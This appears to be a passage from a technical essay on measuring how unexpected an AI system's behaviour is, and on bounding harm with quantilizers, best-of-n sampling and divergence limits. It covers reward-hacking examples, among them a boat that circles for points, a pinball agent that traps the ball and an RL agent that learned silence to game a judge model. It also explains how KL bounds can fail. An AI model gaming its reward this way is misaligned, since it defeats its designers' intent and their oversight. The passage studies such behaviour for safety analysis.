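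Bayesian surprise can give a similar result if the observer has a suitable hypothesis. Suppose an observer thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the lottery is rigged to produce one of 100 famous patterns. Seeing the numbers 1 to 6 drawn raises that probability to about 12 per cent, a Bayesian surprise of 1.9 bits, while an ordinary draw produces almost none. Simplicity theory does not require anyone to have thought of rigging beforehand, which is an advantage when designers have not imagined what their system might do.

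The measure's weakness is that both complexities depend on the observer, and no standard procedure measures either. This matters little in the lottery, because a few bits would barely change a score near 19. It matters much more for the boat, where a few bits can change the sign of the score. With the earlier figures, the simplest explanation for scoring without finishing is that the reward has a loophole (4.32 bits) and the boat exploits it (0.51 bits), or 4.84 bits in all. If the designer can describe the behaviour in 3 bits, its unexpectedness is 1.84 bits. If the description takes 6 bits, the score is negative, so by this measure the behaviour was not unexpected.

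## Whether a surprise score says anything about hazard

If a boat scores points without finishing the race, its behaviour has a surprisal of 7.64 bits for a designer who never thought of the loophole and 0.74 bits for one who gave it a probability of 0.6. The boat does the same thing in both cases. For this reason, Stepney, Polack and Turner's *Engineering Emergence* rejects Ronald and colleagues' test of emergence, which requires the observer to be surprised: "A scientific property of emergence cannot depend on the ignorance of an observer."

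Stepney and her co-authors use the example of the glider, a small pattern that appears to crawl across the grid in Conway's Game of Life, where cells switch on and off by simple rules. If emergence required surprise, gliders would be emergent only the first time somebody saw one, and not even then if that person had already heard them described. Stepney and her co-authors would instead require novelty, meaning structure that the system's rules don't directly describe. They suggest measuring the strength of emergence by how far the language for the whole system differs from the language for its parts, perhaps using relative entropy, also called KL divergence. This keeps some of the same mathematics without depending on an observer's surprise, although somebody still has to choose the two languages.

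A measure of designers' surprise is supposed to depend on what the designers knew, so the objection does little to weaken it. But the objection is a serious problem for anyone who treats the score as a fact about the system, as people are probably most tempted to do when they are worried about safety.

### Harm, hazard and risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

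Neither harm nor hazard depends on an observer. A rock just below the surface is a hazard to boats before anyone has charted it. Risk, however, includes a probability, and if that probability is somebody's degree of belief, the risk they estimate depends on what they know, as surprisal does. But when a designer comes to think a crash more likely, the estimated risk from crashes goes up and the surprisal of a crash goes down.

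ISO 21448 (2022), a standard for road vehicles, sorts driving scenarios into four areas according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. It covers automated functions that can cause harm without any equipment fault, such as a camera system that works as designed but mistakes a white lorry for sky.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

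Developers reduce area 2 by changing the design or restricting where people may use the function. They reduce area 3 by looking for scenarios they haven't thought of, in simulation and on the road. A high surprisal suggests that a scenario belonged in the bottom row, but gives no information about which column it belonged in.

The boat designer can assign a harm to each listed outcome, say 10 units for a crash, 1 for scoring without finishing, and 0 for finishing. The designer then studies the reward code, finds the loophole, and raises the weight on H2 from 0.05 to about 0.856, which gives C a probability of 0.6.

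| | Harm | Surprisal before finding the loophole | Surprisal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: finishes | 0 | 0.38 | 1.80 |
| B: crashes | 10 | 2.43 | 3.26 |
| C: scores only | 1 | 4.65 | 0.74 |
| D: anything else | unknown | 7.57 | 6.75 |

The crash is the worst outcome on the list, but before the loophole is found it has about half the surprisal of C, which does a tenth of the harm. The crash's Bayesian surprise is only 0.01 bits. Finding the loophole changes every surprisal in the table but none of the harms. If all the harms were a thousand times greater, say because the boat now carried passengers, the surprisals would stay the same.

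Estimated risk doesn't track the discovery well either, because it falls when the designer finds the fault in the reward. Before the discovery, crashes and point-scoring together contribute 1.89 units of expected harm per race (0.185 × 10 + 0.03975 × 1). Afterwards they contribute 1.64, because a boat that circles for points crashes less often under H2.

### Safeguards for foreseen cases

A good reply is that designers build safeguards against the outcomes they expect. Suppose the boat designer, who put the chance of a crash at 18.5 per cent, fits a bumper that cuts the harm from a crash from 10 units to 0.5. C has no safeguard and still does 1 unit of harm, so the most surprising outcome on the list is now also the most harmful. On this argument, designers' precautions make surprise and harm correlated, and the correlation should be strongest in systems whose designers have worked hard on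 safety.

The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven defines a black swan, a term Nassim Taleb popularised, as an extreme event that is surprising relative to present knowledge. The definition covers events nobody had conceived of, events that some people knew about but the risk analysts did not, and events the analysts listed but thought too improbable to guard against. The tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 looks like an example of the third kind. A designer would have given such an event its own small probability, so it would score a high surprisal when it happened. An event nobody had conceived of would fall under the catch-all.

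So a surprising result gives designers a reason to check whether any safeguard covers it. They should also check what else depended on the failed forecast. For example, C discredits H1, which accounted for most of the designer's estimate of how often the boat crashes. Bayesian surprise is the better measure for deciding when to make this second check, but a poor one for the first, because D, the outcome least likely to have a safeguard, has almost no Bayesian surprise.

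Surprises can also help a team estimate how much behaviour it has not yet seen. In 1953, I. J. Good published a method for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, and credited Turing with the idea. The method divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 1,000 test races produce 12 kinds of behaviour that appear only once, the chance that the next race shows something new is about 1.2 per cent. This estimate assumes that the next race resembles the test races. It covers areas 3 and 4 together because the count includes harmless oddities.

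### A cap on every outcome

A different reply replaces the designer's forecast with a reference policy whose harm engineers have measured. Let Q(y) be the probability of outcome y under the reference policy and P(y) its probability under a new system. If the new system makes no outcome more than k times as likely, and harm is never negative, then

average harm under P = Σ P(y) × harm(y) ≤ k × Σ Q(y) × harm(y)

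and the right-hand side is k times the average harm of the reference policy. Nobody has to list the harmful outcomes, because the average already includes any that the designers failed to imagine.

Jessica Taylor used this fact in a design she called a quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that ranks the actions of a reference policy by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent. The reference policy might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 per cent, so it takes no action more than 10 times as often as the reference policy does, and its expected harm is at most 10 times as high. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the factor is 100.

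The guarantee can fail if harm can be negative. Suppose half of the reference boat's races do 10 units of unmeasured harm and the other half do 10 units of unmeasured good, so the average harm is zero. A system that picks the top half by score might pick exactly the harmful races. Its average harm would then be 10, even though the guaranteed maximum, twice the reference average, is zero. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the guarantee holds. He splits a system's true performance into the reward its designers wrote down and an implicit reward they left out. If the implicit reward has an upper limit, quantilization gives the best worst-case guarantee. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitating the demonstrations or maximising the written reward gives a better guarantee. If it has neither limit, only imitation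 has any guarantee.

Best-of-n sampling, a common way of improving a language model's answers, also obeys a cap. The program draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one that a reward model, trained to predict people's preferences, scores highest. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities, assuming that there are finitely many answers and that no two have the same score:

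P(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F₋(y)ⁿ

F(y) is the chance that one draw from the reference scores no higher than y, and F₋(y) is the chance that it scores lower. The two differ by Q(y), so P(y) can't exceed n × Q(y).

In a boat race, the program could simulate 10 runs of a reference policy and carry out the one that scores the most points. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 races, the reference policy finishes 979, circles for points in 20 and crashes in 1. Suppose also that circling earns the most points and crashing the fewest.

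| | Harm | Reference | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for points | 1 | 0.020 | 0.183 |
| Finishes | 0 | 0.979 | 0.817 |
| Crashes | 10 | 0.001 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Average harm | | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The limit is 10 × 0.03, or 0.30 units, and the actual average harm is 0.18. If the points counter had a bug that gave crashes the highest score, the average harm would be 0.28, just under the limit. The designer can rely on the limit without knowing about the bug.

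The cap is useful only if the reference policy is very safe. A reference boat with an average harm of 1.9 units would give a limit of 19 for the best of 10, which is more than the 10 units of harm done in the worst race. The limit also rises with n. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) shows that if a reward model's errors follow a normal distribution under the reference policy, the average error in the selected answer's score grows without bound as n increases. A variant of best-of-n designed to protect privacy keeps that error finite.

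The value of k comes from how engineers build a system, and nobody can work it out from one surprising result. A crash has 9.97 bits of surprisal under the reference policy in the table, whether the system crashes exactly as often as the reference (k = 1) or every time (k = 1,000). To estimate k, an investigator needs outcome frequencies for both the system and the reference policy, and harmful outcomes are usually too rare for these to be measured.

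The cap must also hold for the whole course of behaviour. If a boat may take each of 20 turns up to twice as often as the reference does, it may follow a particular route up to 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers do badly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but it assumes that the costs of separate rounds are independent, which isn't true for a boat that repeats the same mistake on every lap.

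Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, a pinball program could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learners exploited the faulty reward in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at pinball and at driving a car up a hill. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. In practice, a quantilizer learns from a limited sample of demonstrations and only approximates the behaviour that the theorem describes.

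### A cap on the average

Developers more often limit the KL divergence of the new system from the reference, KL(P‖Q), which is the average logarithm of P(y)/Q(y). A k-fold cap limits that logarithm to log₂ k bits for every outcome, so the average can't exceed log₂ k bits either. Limiting the average doesn't cap every ratio, because a small average can include a few very large ratios.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence for best-of-n sampling is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Earlier papers had treated this formula as the exact value. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

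For the best of 10, the formula gives 1.40 nats, or 2.02 bits. Suppose a developer instead allows any system within 2.02 bits of the reference boat, which crashes in 0.1 per cent of races. This allows systems that crash in 29 per cent of races, because 0.29 × log₂(0.29/0.001) + 0.71 × log₂(0.71/0.999) is about 2.02. Under a tenfold cap, the crash rate could not exceed 1 per cent.

KL divergence still gives a bound on harm if harm has a maximum, M. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory,

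average harm under P ≤ average harm under Q + M × √(KL(P‖Q)/2)

with the divergence in nats. For the boat, M is 10, so a divergence of 1.40 nats gives a limit of 8.4 units, which is close to the worst possible race. A divergence of 0.01 nats gives 0.74. This second figure might be worth having, but it is still about 25 times the reference boat's average harm.

### When there is no worst case

Some harms have no obvious maximum, and a small KL divergence may then put no limit on the average harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed distributions, in which the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t above zero. If the reference distribution is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, then for any target, however high, there is another distribution with a mean above the target and an arbitrarily small KL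 divergence from the reference.

A small KL divergence can accompany a large increase in average loss. Suppose a trading program's daily loss exceeds x dollars with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. Its average loss is 2 dollars, and the probability of a loss above 1 million dollars is one in a trillion. Suppose a new program raises that probability to one in 10,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average loss is about 202 dollars, but its KL divergence from the old program is only 0.0025 bits. Losses above 1 million dollars are 100 million times as likely as before, but the divergence is small because it multiplies the logarithm of that ratio, 26.6 bits, by their new probability, 0.0001. If the new program could make no outcome more than ten times as likely as before, its average loss would be at most 20 dollars.

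Kwa and his co-authors were mainly interested in reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, training maximises a reward model's score minus a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. The score is the true utility plus an error. If the error makes the score heavy-tailed while utility is light-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no KL divergence, yet are no more useful on average than the original model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

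This is less alarming for harm than the name suggests, because a policy that is no better than the original isn't necessarily worse. The same paper proves that if a quantity is light-tailed under the reference policy, limiting the KL divergence from that policy also limits the quantity's average, which approaches its average under the reference policy as the divergence approaches zero. A designer who knows that harm is light-tailed can therefore limit average harm by limiting the divergence. The trading program fails because its losses are heavy-tailed, and the paper gives financial returns as an example of heavy tails.

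Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model, and used one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best string they found 1 per cent of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gained less than 0.03 in average score, so the gain would not have outweighed the penalty for divergence. They could not search every string, and they note that future sources of reward might have heavier tails.

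Light tails are not enough to make optimisation useful either. In one theorem, the best policy's utility grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks, provided that utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and that utility has no maximum. The same paper says independence probably fails in practice, and gives a case where utility follows a standard normal distribution and the score is right on average at every level of utility, but errors occur only when utility is between −1 and 1. The highest scores then come almost entirely from errors, and selecting for them leaves average utility at zero. Such dependence might explain why researchers have measured over-optimisation of reward models whose scores look light-tailed.

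Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, respond by replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α:

D_α(P‖Q) = log₂ [ Σ P(y)^α / Q(y)^(α−1) ] / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, this becomes KL divergence. As α increases, large ratios count for more, and in the limit it becomes log₂ k, the logarithm of the largest ratio. The trading program's divergence is 0.0025 bits at order 1, 13.3 bits at order 2 and 26.6 bits in the limit. A budget of 1 bit at order 2 would therefore have ruled it out.

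Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget keeps average reward finite if the chance of the reward exceeding t is at most 2 × exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. This covers many heavy-tailed distributions, but not the trading losses, whose power-law tail shrinks more slowly. In experiments with artificially heavy tails and with attacks on the reward model, the higher-order penalties kept the score closer to true quality than the KL penalty did. They also set a tighter limit on how far the system can improve on the reference.

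### When the reference is itself a prediction

The bounds on harm also assume that engineers know what the reference policy does. The reference for a language model is usually another model, trained to predict what people write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a new system can be close to such an imitator without being close to the people it imitates. If a person never takes an action and the imitator gives it a tiny probability, the imitator can be very close to the person, and the new system very close to the imitator, while the new system's KL divergence from the person is infinite.

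Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which predicts people's actions by weighting programs as Solomonoff's predictor does. For any program in the imitator's collection that describes people's behaviour, a slightly longer program behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues reward as effectively as possible. No data collected before the event can distinguish the two, so if the longer program is 20 bits longer, the imitator gives it at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, of the original's weight. When the event occurs, a reinforcement learner can switch to the reward-seeking behaviour with certainty, and its KL divergence from the imitator will be at most about 20 bits.

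In the theorem, the event E is unprecedented and occurs at time t, and v is any value below the best achievable. There is then a policy whose value exceeds v and whose KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, is less than

K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d

K is Kolmogorov complexity, U is the utility function, ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The amount of training data doesn't appear in the formula. More data can only make unprecedented events more complex to describe, and the authors prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

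The k-fold bound still holds given this result, but only if the designer uses the imitator's own average harm. If the switch does a million units of harm and the imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of making it, the switch adds 1 unit to the imitator's average. A system that always switches has a k of a million, so the bound correctly allows for a million units of harm. Using the average harm of the people, who never switch, would be a mistake. An engineer who measures the imitator only in familiar situations will probably make this mistake, because the imitator and the people differ mainly in new situations.

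Cohen's team tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played a student and also served as the reference policy for an agent playing the teacher. The agent earned reward when a second model judged the student's replies positive, and it had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation. The agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward every time. A budget of 20 nats was enough for the agent to start the silence early, and continuing it used little more. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time.

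A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and the authors doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. GPT-3.5 preferred the reference model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's in about 85 per cent of comparisons. The result was bad but not catastrophic, and the experiment did not test the claim that the highest-reward behaviour is generally simple. It suggests that developers should measure the total divergence over a whole conversation, since a low figure per token can hide a single early change that lasts.

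The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its leading hypotheses about the person it imitates. If the true description of the person is among those hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, so a limit on the system's KL divergence from the imitator limits its divergence from the person at least as tightly. The probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and the system asks a human for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to build a practical version.

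### Multiplying surprise by harm

Some measures include consequences in the score. Researchers who study creativity have proposed multiplying an idea's utility by how much people learned about that utility from a trial. They measure this learning as Bayesian surprise, calculated from people's beliefs about the utility. They describe high-scoring ideas as having "implausible utility".

Suppose an engineer expects a new training method to be worth 2 units, with a standard deviation of 1. After testing the method, the engineer believes it is worth 6 units, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both beliefs follow normal distributions, the engineer has learned 12.0 bits, and the score is 6 × 12.0, or 72. If the engineer had expected 6 units from the start, with the same standard deviation of 1, they would have learned only 0.46 bits and the score would be 2.8, even though the method is equally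 useful in both cases.

A safety team could replace utility with harm, but it would then have to choose which kind of surprise to multiply harm by, and that choice can reverse the ranking. With surprisal, the boat's crash scores 24.3 (10 × 2.43) and C scores 4.65. With Bayesian surprise, the crash scores 0.12 and C scores 3.29. The crash ranks first under surprisal mainly because of its harm, but C ranks first under Bayesian surprise because the designer learned something about the reward from it.

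Either product would be a bad way to rank hazards, because a danger that everybody understands scores close to zero. C's score on the first product falls from 4.65 to 0.74 when the designer finds the loophole, even though nobody has repaired it. The products are better suited to deciding which past results to investigate first. In a register of hazards, designers can record harm and surprisal in separate columns. They can then list a harmful result with high surprisal as a former member of area 3, and the crash's harm stays at 10 units however many crashes the designer has seen.

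## Experiments on which measures track human surprise

In the boat race, scoring points without finishing has the highest Bayesian surprise and "anything else" has the highest surprisal. The formulas can't show which would surprise a designer more, because that is a question about people. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tried to answer it by recording things that tend to accompany surprise, such as where people look, how quickly they respond, how wide their pupils open and what they say when asked.

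### Where people look

Itti and Baldi tested their own measure by tracking the eye movements of eight people as they watched clips of television, video games and crowded outdoor scenes. The 50 clips ran for just over 25 minutes in total, and each clip had four viewers. Together the viewers made 10,192 saccades, the quick jumps the eye makes from one point to another.

A program scored every location on the screen on six measures. Three described the still image: variation in brightness, density of edges, and entropy. Three also responded to change: motion, saliency (how far a location stands out as an outlier), and Bayesian surprise. For each measure, the researchers used KL divergence to quantify the difference between the scores at the points where people's eyes landed and the scores at random points.

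Bayesian surprise did best, with a result nearly 20 per cent higher than that of saliency, which came second, and 60 per cent higher than that of entropy, the best of the still-image measures. About 72 per cent of saccades went to locations with above-average Bayesian surprise, and this rose to 84 per cent where all four viewers looked at the same place. Random saccades would probably have landed on above-average locations less than half the time, because high scores covered only small parts of the screen.

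Surprisal was not one of the six measures. The entropy measure described how varied a patch of the image was, and saliency was only a rough equivalent of improbability. The program's "beliefs" were simple models of image patches, built from 72 detectors of features such as colour and movement. In a fuller version published in 2009, Itti and Baldi called this a low-level, sensory form of surprise. A map made from the other three viewers' eye movements predicted the fourth viewer's gaze better than any of the six measures did, so viewers were probably responding to things the program couldn't represent, such as what was happening in the story. The experiment is good evidence that Bayesian surprise predicts attention to moving images, but it provides little evidence about a designer's beliefs.

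### Unlikely events and changed beliefs

Electrodes on the scalp pick up a positive peak in voltage, called the P300, about 300 milliseconds after a rare event. In *Trial-by-trial fluctuations in the event-related electroencephalogram reflect dynamic changes* (2008), Mars, Debener and colleagues asked people to respond quickly to images, and varied each image's probability across 12 blocks of trials. They calculated what an ideal observer learning the probabilities along the way would have expected on each trial. This observer's surprisal explained the size of the P300 better than an alternative based on KL divergence.

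Such a result depends on the observer as well as the formula, because a good formula can perform worse than a bad one if researchers guess wrongly what participants expected. Kolossa, Fingscheidt and colleagues (2013), in *A Model-Based Approach to Trial-By-Trial P300 Amplitude Fluctuations*, point out that the observer in the 2008 study tracked only long-term frequencies. They propose one that also gives weight to the last few images and to whether the images have been alternating.

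Unlikely events usually also change people's beliefs, so it is hard to tell whether a reaction follows the improbability or the change in belief. O'Reilly, Schüffelgen and colleagues (2013), in *Dissociable effects of surprise and model update in parietal and anterior cingulate cortex*, separated the two with coloured dots. Seventeen participants looked at the centre of a screen and moved their eyes as fast as they could to a dot on a surrounding circle. For 10 to 20 trials in a row, most dots clustered in one part of the circle. Then the cluster moved and the dots changed colour. A quarter of the dots were grey and could appear anywhere, and participants knew that these didn't help predict where later dots would be. A grey dot in an odd place was therefore improbable but uninformative, like D in the boat race. The first dot in a new colour was usually both improbable and informative, like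 C.

Participants' eyes took longer to reach both kinds of unexpected dot. On the trial after a grey dot, their eyes took 408 milliseconds, compared with 402 on ordinary trials, so the grey dot had hardly changed what participants expected. Participants looked for longer at the first dot in a new colour than at a grey one, but the evidence for this is weak, because the reported p-value of 0.03 appears to come from a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

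Pupil size gave clearer evidence. O'Reilly and colleagues used a Bayesian learner to calculate, for each trial, the surprisal of the dot's position and how much it should have changed the forecast. Higher surprisal went with wider pupils between about 0.5 and 0.9 seconds after the dot appeared, while a larger change in the forecast went with narrower pupils between about 0.7 and 1.2 seconds. They found the same opposite effects in a second experiment with 18 people. In brain scans, surprisal correlated with activity in the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in planning eye movements. The change in forecast correlated with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, where surprisal had no detectable effect.

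The study's measure of change compares forecasts of the dot's position before and after each trial, so it is closer to postdictive surprise than to Bayesian surprise. Participants could also use the colours to identify which surprises to learn from, but a designer whose boat does something strange has no such cue.

Visalli and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to the timing of events. Some events in their task came at surprising moments but gave participants no reason to revise their expectations. Surprise affected a late positive wave of the P300 type, and belief revision affected a later, longer-lasting one. Modirshanechi and colleagues single this study out because in most others, researchers only test which measure fits the data slightly better, without looking for cases where the measures' predictions differ.

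In 2015 Kolossa's group had participants watch balls drawn from an urn and infer which urn they came from, so the task had hidden hypotheses (the urns) as well as visible outcomes (the balls). Bayesian surprise best explained an early part of the late brain response, towards the front of the head. Postdictive surprise best explained a part further back, and surprisal best explained a slower wave that followed. These results suggest that the term "P300" covers several reactions, each of which may follow a different measure.

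*Neural surprise in somatosensory Bayesian learning* (Gijsen, Grundei and colleagues, 2021) added confidence-corrected surprise to the comparison. It used brain recordings from 40 people who each received about 4,000 mild electric pulses at the wrist. The pulses came in weak or strong runs, and participants had to count occasional triple pulses. Between about 70 and 200 milliseconds after a pulse, confidence-corrected surprise explained the brain's response better than surprisal or Bayesian surprise. There was weaker evidence for Bayesian surprise from about 140 milliseconds. No measure was clearly best around the time of the P300, where Mars and his co-authors had found that surprisal did best.

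Gijsen and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, and it identified the right measure in all 100 simulations. They set the noise to a level typical of their recordings, with 750 times the variance of the surprise signal. A measure can therefore fit the data clearly better than the others over thousands of pulses and still predict almost nothing about the reaction to any single pulse.

Some evidence also suggests that the P300 doesn't track probability at all. In *P300 response modulation reflects breaches of non-probabilistic expectations*, participants had to detect a target after a cue showed where it was likely to appear, and the researchers varied the cue's reliability. If a cue is right 90 per cent of the time in one block and 60 per cent in another, a wrong cue has a surprisal of 3.32 bits in the first and 1.32 bits in the second. Reaction times did depend on the cue's reliability,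 but the P300 depended only on whether the cue had been right. People may register that a cue was wrong without registering how unlikely this was.

A larger P300 also does not always mean that a person has learned more. *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* compared two kinds of rare event, lasting changes and one-off oddities. Both produced a similar positive EEG response. A larger response went with more learning when participants expected lasting changes, and with less learning when they expected oddities. The brain response alone therefore could not show whether a person's beliefs had changed.

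### Tasks that cannot tell the measures apart

Many of these experiments could not have distinguished some of the measures, however many people took part. Suppose a screen shows mostly red squares and a few blue discs, and the proportions sometimes change without warning. After a change, a participant would go back to considering the two equally likely. If she currently gives blue a probability of 0.1, a blue disc has a surprisal of 3.32 bits and a Bayes factor surprise of 0.5/0.1, or 5. A red square has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and a Bayes factor surprise of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. Because the 0.5 never varies, both measures depend only on the current probability and rise as it falls, so any reaction that increases with one must increase with the other.

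Modirshanechi and colleagues call such starting beliefs flat. They list 13 kinds of task used to study surprise, and in 11 of them every observation is equally probable under the starting beliefs. The urn task is one of the two exceptions. They add that nearly flat starting beliefs cause a similar problem in practice, because the difference between the measures becomes too small to detect. Participants may also expect sudden changes in a task that has none, in which case the researchers will have calculated the wrong surprise values.

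Surprisal and Bayesian surprise differ even when starting beliefs are flat, because Bayesian surprise still depends on what each hypothesis predicted. This criticism therefore does not invalidate the comparisons that Mars, O'Reilly and Gijsen made between surprisal and belief change. It mainly affects claims that a reaction tracks surprisal rather than the detection of a change.

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* speculates that the brain computes at least one measure from each of its four classes and uses them for different purposes. That would explain why different measures perform best in different experiments, but it is hard to test because almost any mixture of results would fit it. In *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities*, a model that kept a separate surprise for each sense explained brain activity better than a model with one combined surprise,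 which also counts against the idea that surprise is a single quantity.

### What people call surprising

The studies described so far measured surprise indirectly, without needing to ask participants whether they felt it. In *Human Perception of Surprise*, Chhibber, Goh and colleagues (2018) asked 106 online participants directly. They showed each person 15 facts about a topic, all of the form "X belongs to the category Y". Participants marked each fact as surprising or not, said whether they had known it, and ranked five of the facts.

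The researchers compared these answers with the output of two algorithms. One scored a fact as surprising if the subject was unlike the other members of a tightly knit category, judging by their Wikipedia articles. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.27 with people's average ratings, so they accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in the ranks. People called 49 per cent of the facts with above-median scores surprising, compared with 27 per cent of those below. The second algorithm used how often words appeared together on web pages. Of the 85 people who commented on the algorithms' rankings, 69 thought at least one was close to their own view, but the researchers didn't include a random ranking to show how readily people would agree with any ranking.

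Participants' prior knowledge had a much larger effect. In the statistical model, the odds that participants called a fact surprising were about 60 times lower if they said they already knew it. This fits surprisal, since a fact has a probability near 1 for someone who knows it, but it also fits most other measures. Neither algorithm calculated surprisal or Bayesian surprise, because nobody had recorded what the participants believed before they saw the facts. Chhibber and colleagues also found some agreement between people, with 10 of the 13 who ranked facts about human-animal hybrids putting "furry fandom" first.

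Two psychological theories reject probability as the starting point for explaining surprise. *Why some surprises are more surprising than others* (Meadhbh Foster and Mark Keane, 2015) argues that people judge how surprising an event is by how much work it takes to explain. For example, a thief or a hole in a pocket would readily explain a missing wallet, but no explanation comes to mind for a belt that has vanished from someone's trousers. In eight experiments, mostly with short stories that had unexpected endings, the difficulty of explaining the ending best predicted people's surprise ratings. A partial explanation lowered the ratings, and having to find three explanations instead of one raised them.

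The last finding is hard to explain with any measure based on prior beliefs. Both groups read the same story with the same ending, so surprisal and Bayesian surprise should have been the same for both, yet a task they did afterwards changed how surprising they found the ending. Simplicity theory comes closer to explaining it, because it includes the length of the simplest causal explanation for an event. But Foster and Keane's ratings depended on the effort of finding an explanation, which may be great even if the explanation is short.

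Karl Halvor Teigen and Gideon Keren (2003), in *Surprises: low probabilities or high contrasts?*, propose instead that surprise depends mainly on how strongly an event contrasts with the one people expected. Suppose two designers each give circling a probability of 10 per cent. The first assigns the remaining 90 per cent to finishing, while the second spreads it evenly over nine other outcomes. Circling has a surprisal of 3.32 bits for both, but only the first designer definitely expected something else. In experiments, Teigen and Keren found that people's surprise ratings follow the contrast even when probability alone would predict something else.

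Excess surprisal captures part of this, giving the first designer 2.85 bits and the second none, but it doesn't measure how different the event is from what people expected. If the designer's list of outcomes is fine enough, a boat that finishes one second later than predicted may be as improbable as a boat that catches fire, but few people would find the two equally surprising. Surprisal and Bayesian surprise treat outcomes as labels and don't account for how similar the outcomes are.

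### Reading times and language models

Reading experiments provide much more data than experiments with dots or pulses. People spend longer on a word when the preceding text makes it improbable, and researchers can calculate the surprisal of every word using a language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next word. In *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy (2013) found that reading time increases in proportion to surprisal across six orders of magnitude in word probability. Halving a word's probability therefore adds about the same delay whether the word was likely or unlikely in that position.

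This is evidence for the logarithm in surprisal, which the brain studies mostly assume. State prediction error is almost the same for a word with one chance in 100 as for a word with one chance in a million, so if reading time were proportional to it, people would spend about equally long on both. But a delay doesn't show that a reader feels surprised, because readers slow down for thousands of words that they would never call surprising.

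Early studies found that language models that were better at predicting text also gave surprisals that fitted reading times better. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler, 2023) found the reverse for larger models. It tested five models from the GPT-Neo family and eight from the OPT family on two sets of reading times, and within each family, the models that predicted text better fitted reading times worse. Names of people and places were far more predictable to the larger models than to readers, so the models' surprisals underestimated how long readers spend on names. Oh and Schuler think the larger models have memorised sequences that no ordinary reader would know. In another 2023 paper, they found that most models fitted reading times best after training on about two billion tokens,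 and worse after that.

Larger models might have fitted human reading worse because they had already seen the test passages in training. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) found little overlap between the passages and two large training sets, and larger models trained on this data still fitted worse. Researchers normally take a language model's prediction from the last of its many layers. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) took predictions from earlier layers and found that large models then fitted human reading as well as small ones, and sometimes better. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the worse fit, but the last layer's probabilities, which are normally used to calculate surprisal, do get further from human expectations as models improve.

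An investigator who uses a language model as a stand-in for designers faces the same difficulty. Suppose a boat's designers would have given circling a probability of 5 per cent, and a large, better-informed model gives it 50 per cent. The model's surprisal is 1 bit, while the designers' would have been 4.32 bits. The model may well forecast better, but its surprisal doesn't measure how unexpected circling was to the designers. The investigator would need to compare several models' forecasts with forecasts that designers had written down for other systems, and choose the model that matches them best, even if a newer one predicts the systems better.

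### From laboratory tasks to designers

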